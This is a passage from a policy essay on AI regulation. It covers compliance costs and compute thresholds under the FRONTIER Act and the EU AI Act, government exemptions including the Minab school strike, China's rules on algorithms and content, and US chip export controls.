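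A fixed maximum fine weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, one day's maximum fine for a single violation would be 5 per cent of that revenue. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in the same amount in less than an hour. Courts could impose smaller fines, but Amodei's framework addresses the disparity more directly by tying penalties to global annual revenue.

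### How a compute threshold ages

Sacks objected in October to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill and returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

A rough calculation shows why that gap matters. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip in 2024 and 2025, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second if it runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, one training run would cost about this much:

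| Training compute | Rental cost | $5 million in compliance costs, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 36 per cent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 3.6 per cent |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.36 per cent |

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP exempts most startups because they can't afford a training run that large, but a threshold of 10²⁵ exempts far fewer. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the $14 million run would cost $3.5 million after five years, less than the compliance costs in the example. Sacks is right that a threshold based on compute alone would eventually cover much smaller companies.

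But the draft bill was based on Anthropic's June framework, which doesn't rely on compute alone. With the framework's financial threshold, the law would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion developing it, which would exclude most of Silicon Valley. Amodei made a similar defence in August, saying Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*).

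Sacks's objection fits the EU's AI Act better, which has no financial threshold for its strictest duties on models. A developer can try to avoid those duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but making that case still costs a small company money. The Commission can also amend the Act's computing threshold as computing becomes more efficient.

Over time, a fixed threshold also misses models that have become dangerous with less training. The Center for Data Innovation points to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output, giving it much of the larger model's ability. It also notes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. An early example is V3, a strong model for its time from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the cost of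 the final training run in 2024 at $5.6 million. That run used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model would fall below every threshold in the table.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models, but the March amendments removed that provision. The change saved developers of smaller models some money but left a gap in the law.

To fix both problems, an agency would need the power to raise and lower thresholds. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the department to conduct a review at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. But since the department can only raise the thresholds, it could exempt harmless models but not cover dangerous ones that fall below the threshold. Even an agency with the power to do both may not use it. Dickinson warns of "ossification", where rulemaking becomes so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid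 it and leave outdated rules in place.

LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* recommend using compute as a first filter and combining it with tiers, exemptions and tests of what models can do. That seems the best approach, since compute is easy to count before training starts and a model's danger comes from its abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal agency to develop a definition based on abilities in consultation with the private sector. The agency would probably need the companies' expertise, but the companies would then be helping to decide which of them to regulate.

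### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most AI startups adapt another company's model or build a product on it instead of training a large model themselves, so the frontier thresholds are a poor guide to their costs.

In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that much compute would cost about $4.7 million at the prices assumed above. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on specialised data, uses much less. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

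The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This probably means a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But a startup that downloads a model already above 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it might also count as having trained a frontier model. It would then have to file the reports required of developers of every size. The sponsors say they do not want to burden startups, so they should be willing to add a sentence ruling this out.

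Companies that only use or sell AI products face different rules. The June draft did not directly cover most of them, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave in place state rules on using AI, such as those in Colorado and California for software that makes or helps make important decisions about people.

The EU's high-risk rules will probably cost small companies more than its rules on frontier models will. A ten-person startup that sells hiring software built on OpenAI's model is the provider of a high-risk system, so it will have to manage risks, keep records and document the product itself. The Act does not exempt small companies, but it gives them simpler paperwork, lower caps on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. This reverses the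 usual capture argument, because the rules that burden startups most address everyday harm, while the warnings about catastrophe that Andreessen and Sacks distrust have mostly led to rules for very large companies.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on how broad technology rules affect competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Like the high-risk rules, it applies to companies of nearly every size.

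*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, for services such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week after it took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

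The study measured concentration by squaring each vendor's market share and adding up the results, which gives large vendors extra weight. For example, a market split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three vendors scores 0.38. If the shares become 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the score rises to 0.46, an increase of about a fifth. Much of the increase the study found came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

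The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect on advertising vendors lasted. Small vendors may have lost business for reasons other than the cost of compliance. A website shares responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so its owner may have felt safer with a well-known vendor. The same could happen with AI if hospitals and banks decide that buying from a large developer is easier to defend to a regulator. In that case, exempting startups from the paperwork would not help them much.

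*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects. It used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, and concluded that the law led about a third of them to leave and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. The drop in new apps is more worrying than the departures, because many of the apps that left had few users, and nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. But the law affected apps across the store at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes, such as Google's own efforts to clean up the store.

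A third study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to European consumers. Profits fell by about 8 per cent at companies exposed to the law and by almost twice that at small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

Together, the studies are good evidence that a broad rule can hurt small companies more than large ones, even when its purpose is to protect the public. They measure how the privacy law harmed competition, and someone who values privacy might still think the law was justified. They are much weaker evidence about SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because both exempt small companies from their most expensive duties.

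### Estimates of what the AI Act will cost

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or around 4 per cent, to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking that the system complied could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that now wants a narrower definition of frontier models, published a far higher estimate that year, putting the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. It estimated that a small company with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which would cut its profit by 40 per cent if it normally earned €1 million.

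Much of the difference comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own work. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, and of maintaining it at about €71,000 a year. A company pays this whether it sells one system or 50, so the burden is greatest for small companies. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, objected that the higher estimate treated worst cases as typical. Many companies already have such procedures, for example because they make medical devices, and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

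The Commission's average is of little use to a startup building its first product, which has to set everything up from nothing. The €31 billion figure overstates the cost to the whole economy if it assumes that most companies are in that position. Both estimates are also based on the 2021 proposal, which legislators have since changed considerably.

Good figures for actual spending are still scarce. The EU has not yet applied its high-risk rules, and state laws on frontier models are very new. In November 2025 the Commission said its digital omnibus could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this is another forecast, and it includes savings from changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity rules. The debate about compliance costs therefore relies on predictions, often from people who already favour or oppose the law. Regulators could collect better evidence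 cheaply by asking a sample of companies each year how many staff hours and how much outside help compliance took.

### Computing power as a barrier

Computing power is a much larger obstacle than compliance for companies that want to train frontier models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A company also has to pay for failed experiments, researchers, and the chips that run the finished model for customers.

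The FRONTIER Act's thresholds show how compliance costs compare with developers' spending on AI. A developer reaches the tier with yearly audits only after spending $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of $333 million a year. Compliance at $5 million a year would add 1.5 per cent to that. In the tier that requires licensed evaluators, average spending is at least $3.3 billion a year, and the same cost would add 0.15 per cent. If compliance cost ten times as much, it would add 15 per cent in the lower tier and 1.5 per cent in the higher one. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn, so $5 million would be less than 0.01 per cent of it.

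Like Whittaker, Amodei thinks the need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power and that open-weight models only partly solve this. He has an obvious interest in blaming chips rather than the rules his company supports, but the figures support his view at the frontier. They support it less well for companies a few months behind. A developer that can train a useful model for $5.6 million, as DeepSeek did counting only the final run, would nearly double its costs if it had to spend $5 million on compliance. Small-firm exemptions are most valuable to developers like this, and the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models already apply to many of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties start at around 10²³ FLOP, or about $140,000 of computing at the prices used above.

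Delay could be a bigger barrier than the cost of compliance. Sacks warned in August that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A company with one product that spends $30 million a month would lose $60 million if it waited two months for permission to release its model. That is twelve times the yearly compliance cost in the example, and a larger competitor could keep selling its older models in the meantime. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that could cause such delays. The bill would require every developer above a compute threshold to submit its models for government testing before selling them. The FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders but has no such queue.

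Relaxing safety rules will do little to bring more companies to the frontier while a single training run costs $1 billion. Legislators who want more competition there could do more by making computing power cheaper for newcomers. In June 2026, a House committee approved a modest step, the CREATE AI Act, which would establish a national resource giving researchers access to computing power and data. It would help universities and small companies run experiments, but would be little help with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

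## Whether governments bind themselves

AI rules often exempt armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, so governments may remain free to do what they forbid companies to do.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. Other uses of the same systems are covered, so if an army lends the police its surveillance software to watch a demonstration, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

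The legal reason is Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Act's preamble adds that, for military uses, international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

Critics answer that the treaty does not require such a broad exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecoms companies storing customers' data for the French state, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the judgment left surveillance largely to national law when agencies carry it out themselves, without imposing duties on companies. The EU could therefore probably have regulated companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies, but it had a weaker basis for regulating the agencies.

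The drafting history partly supports the critics. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments added exclusions for defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022, and the European Parliament's version of June 2023 left those additions out. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in 2025 that France had led the campaign in closed meetings for wide exemptions. The treaty would have protected national security powers even if the Act had not mentioned them, so the governments that insisted on an explicit exclusion evidently wanted more certainty than the treaty gave them.

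### Police and border authorities

The Act covers policing, but with many exceptions. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places altogether. The final Act bans police from using it except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in crimes on a fixed list of serious offences. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if they are refused. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

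The rules are looser for searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk rather than banning. This distinction matters in Hungary, where parliament voted in March 2025 to ban events like Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending is a minor offence and isn't on the Act's list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching, so the government could argue that the search isn't live. Civil liberties groups argued that matching can be fast enough to count as live. To prevent evasion, the Act counts searches with "limited short delays" as live, but it doesn't specify how short the delays have to be.

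Several of the Act's ordinary duties are also lighter for police and migration authorities:

| Duty | Usual rule | Police, migration and border control |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a high-risk system | In a public EU database | In a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read |
| Checking a biometric match | Two qualified people must confirm it | EU or national law can waive the second check |
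| Telling people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Required | Not required where the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime |

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a smuggler who knew exactly which travel patterns trigger a border search could avoid them. But a public entry could list a border agency's risk-scoring system, its maker and its purpose while revealing little about how to evade it. An asylum seeker who does not know that the system exists can hardly challenge its score.

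The Act still binds governments in important ways. Its ban on social scoring applies to public authorities too, and many systems for policing and asylum count as high-risk. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. Each country may also decide how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a government could break even strict duties without being fined.

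People also have some protection outside the Act. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights when police used facial recognition to identify him and find him in the Moscow metro. The judgment came almost four years after his arrest, and he had to discover for himself how the police had found him. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, the first binding one, adds little protection. It excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to national security activities, although those activities must still comply with human rights law.

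### American safeguards that a president can withdraw

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The state had little choice, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. Any general limits on how the US military and intelligence agencies use AI therefore have to come from Congress or the president, and so far they have come mostly from presidents.

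In April 2025, the Trump administration's budget office issued a memorandum that requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact and provide a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, which came under President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 of October 2024. The framework accompanying NSM-25 banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

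President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers". It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their staff use them. It also forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

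Lau and colleagues describe the old directive as centred on civil rights and privacy. The new one refers to civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens, but does not mention discrimination. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because the law already prohibited such surveillance. If an agency bought phone location records from a data broker and used AI to work out who attended a protest, the ban would not stop it as long as the government's lawyers considered this legal. The Biden framework would have banned it if the agency was tracking people solely for protesting.

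*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitment to rights "lip service". Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change, because both administrations wanted humans to remain accountable. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

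The memorandum narrows one of those possibilities by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The provision was aimed at Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A supplier's terms are a poor substitute for law, since nobody elected the supplier, but they were one of the few limits that did not depend on the executive's judgement.

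It is too early to judge the policy as a whole. The memorandum ordered a classified annex and new governance rules for national security systems within 90 days, and these could restore some of the old safeguards. It also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or curtailed that judgement. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A more basic difficulty, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

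NSPM-11 includes a standard clause, also found in Biden's memorandum, saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Both presidents' safeguards therefore last only as long as a president wants them. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules and the surveillance ban into law. A Senate panel has made a start by approving rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

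### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some early counts were above 165. There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March, citing an American official, that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The UN mission also found the United States responsible.

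Reporters have also worked out much of how the school became a target. The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the school was fenced off from the compound and gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. All this was visible in publicly available satellite images, yet the US Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as part of the military site. An analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

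AI's role is much less clear. The US military used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the school's site among its recommended targets and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who relied on old information.

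These accounts are compatible. Software that ranks targets from a database will repeat the database's errors, and a reviewer who looks at the same database will have little reason to object. AI may have made matters worse mainly by speeding up the process. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time to compare the label with a recent photograph. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, because the reported mistake was an outdated label, which a system that recognised every building correctly could still have repeated.

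The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude had any part in selecting the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Legal responsibility is also contested. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concludes that US forces failed to take feasible precautions, a serious breach of the laws of war. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That finding requires less proof than a criminal conviction, which would normally depend on showing that someone intended to attack a civilian building. An honest belief that the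 school was a barracks could therefore prevent a conviction, but it would not excuse the failure to check.

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

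*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that military AI divides responsibility for a killing among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians until nobody is fully responsible. That argument, made about a different war, only partly fits Minab, because the chain of command already makes commanders responsible and the available accounts identify failures by people. But the institution under suspicion controls the evidence and decides when to release it. If a company investigated its own fatal accident and kept the results secret for nine months, its conduct would strengthen the case for an outside regulator.

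Minab also shows how easily a government can weaken safeguards it has imposed on itself. Biden's framework was still in place in February, but its rule on casualty estimates did not prevent the strike. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to cuts to their staff and role. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said that armies rarely ask for AI tools that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Such tools seem feasible. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with public maps, which might have flagged the school for a person to review.

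### China's rules on algorithms and content

China regulates AI companies more tightly than the United States does, and political opposition is one of the harms it wants them to prevent. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company must register any recommendation algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It files a description and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The same rules let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid unfair price differences based on users' habits, and require delivery platforms to protect riders' pay and rest.

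China's 2023 measures on generative AI extended registration to chatbots and similar services, and required a security assessment for those that could influence public opinion. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the country's image. They must also prevent discrimination, protect personal data and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service.

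A technical document from February 2024 shows how companies put this into practice. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values. These include subversion and separatism, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other 23 include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A provider must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In a test with 300 of each, the model would have to refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

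Outside tests confirm that Chinese models censor political answers. In January 2025 the security company Promptfoo put 1,360 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's R1, which refused about 85 per cent of them. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary users meet censorship. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu made a better comparison by asking Chinese and American models the same 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. The Chinese models censored more even when the questions were in English, so a shortage of uncensored Chinese training text is probably not the whole explanation.

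Refusals are also easier to notice than slanted answers. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre's job includes assessing adversaries' AI, so it has an interest in such findings, but this one is consistent with the independent tests and with what Chinese law requires.

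China's rules also address harms that worry people in other countries. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and hidden labels identifying the provider in the file. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These requirements make it easier to trace a fraudster who clones someone's voice, but also someone who mocks an official.

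During a campaign against AI misuse in the spring of 2025, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included impersonation, rumours and harm to minors. These official totals do not show how many of the removals were political.

The most recent changes have the same mixture of aims. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, cover AI for the first time and provide for both research support and stronger monitoring of risks. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user mentioned suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. California's law on companion chatbots has similar aims, but the Chinese draft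 also banned content that endangers national security.

China has mostly issued guidance on catastrophic risk. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A desire to control speech would not explain those parts well.

The Chinese state needs few explicit exemptions. The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover models that the army or a ministry uses internally. Facial recognition rules from June 2025 require companies to offer people another way to identify themselves, but they allow cameras in public places where public security requires them. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, so anyone who challenges the police's view of public security has little chance of success.

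### What an exemption proves

Most countries let ambulances break the speed limit because the exemption, like the limit itself, is meant to save lives. It doesn't suggest that speed limits exist to give ambulance drivers power. If the mayor's relatives could also ignore the limit, people would be right to suspect favouritism, but the limit would still protect pedestrians from everyone else.

The EU AI Act has a good reason to let police use live facial recognition to find an abducted child. The non-public register of migration systems is harder to defend, because it hides even basic facts from the people those systems are used to assess. The national security exclusion falls between the two, because it has a real basis in the Treaty on European Union but governments made it broader than they probably had to. These exceptions don't make the whole Act a cover for state power, since a law written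 for that purpose would hardly have restricted police use of facial recognition at all.

NSPM-11 is better evidence about the priorities of the administration that wrote it than about AI governance in general. It replaced specific bans with a promise to obey the law, and left the executive to interpret that law, often in secret. Someone can reasonably conclude that this administration values speed and freedom of action over limits on itself, and still want Congress to require safety tests for frontier models.

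The best evidence that China's rules serve power is the ban on harming the country's image, which is a duty rather than an exemption. The ban protects the government from its critics and is not plausibly needed to prevent fraud, protect children or stop biological weapons. But the rules on labelling, minors and unfair pricing would work just as well without it.

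## What chip export controls are for

Unlike most AI rules, which apply to a kind of system or use, US export controls on AI chips apply to destinations, above all China. They do not limit what an American company can train on a chip, but they can bar it from shipping that chip to Shanghai. American officials have defended the controls both as protection against weapons and surveillance and as a way to stay ahead.

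### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their speed. It measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

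Companies can still apply to export chips above the limit. BIS considers some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20, designed for China | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
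| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The controls also cover the machines that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the kinds of factory in China that need licences for American equipment, including those making advanced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Applications for Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories get case-by-case review. Americans also need a licence to help such factories in person.

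Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so rules that stopped at the American border would achieve little. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, this authority covers practically all high-end chips, because they all have some connection to the United States.

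The Entity List names companies to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides which companies go on it.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The first version of the controls, in October 2022, restricted only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as fast as the H100 for AI work but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

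In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement. Eighteen close allies would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s until 2027, with ways for approved companies to exceed the cap. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, to stop companies from storing them where someone might steal them.

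The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026. The removal included the control on model weights, even though the government had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models that June.

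### Permission to sell

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China during 2025. In April it stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and in July it said it would allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the reversal as part of a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to China, and that the government would take 25 per cent.

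Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into practice in January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, or let one use the chips remotely.
- The buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security.
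- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Total exports of a chip to China must not exceed half of the computing power that customers in the United States have received in the same chip.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

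But the company could rent them there. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole and names Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access. BIS issued a rule to restrict this in November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this much have until February 2027 to obtain a licence.

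The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS thinks people might divert the chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

### The security case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) describes China using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. Four of the 28 Chinese organisations the rule singled out were involved with supercomputers that US officials believed were used in nuclear explosive activities.

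China's policy of "military-civil fusion" explains why BIS did not simply refuse sales to the Chinese army. The policy moves technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, so an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. If that is right, a rule based on the customer's declared purpose would be easy to evade, and a rule covering the whole country is a crude but reasonable substitute.

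Cyberattacks are a newer part of the case. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed lists sophisticated hacking among the dangers that prompted the diffusion rule, and the danger has become much more serious since models began breaking into well-defended networks. Limits on chips make it harder to train such a model but do much less to stop someone from using one, because a single attack needs little computing power. Attackers can also use American models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

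For people worried about AI escaping control, the most important argument for export controls is that a longer American lead leaves more time for safety work. If American developers are twelve months ahead, they could spend six months making their next model safer and still be first. If they are three months ahead, the same delay would put them behind, and they may decide against it. Amodei's November essay therefore calls for both export controls and limits on the speed of development.

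This argument works only if developers spend the time on safety. The chip controls don't require that, and a company can just as easily use its lead to win customers or build the next model sooner. The argument will be stronger if Congress also passes a law on frontier models. Controls might also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, but they could equally give the United States something to offer in return.

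### The case that the aim is to stay ahead

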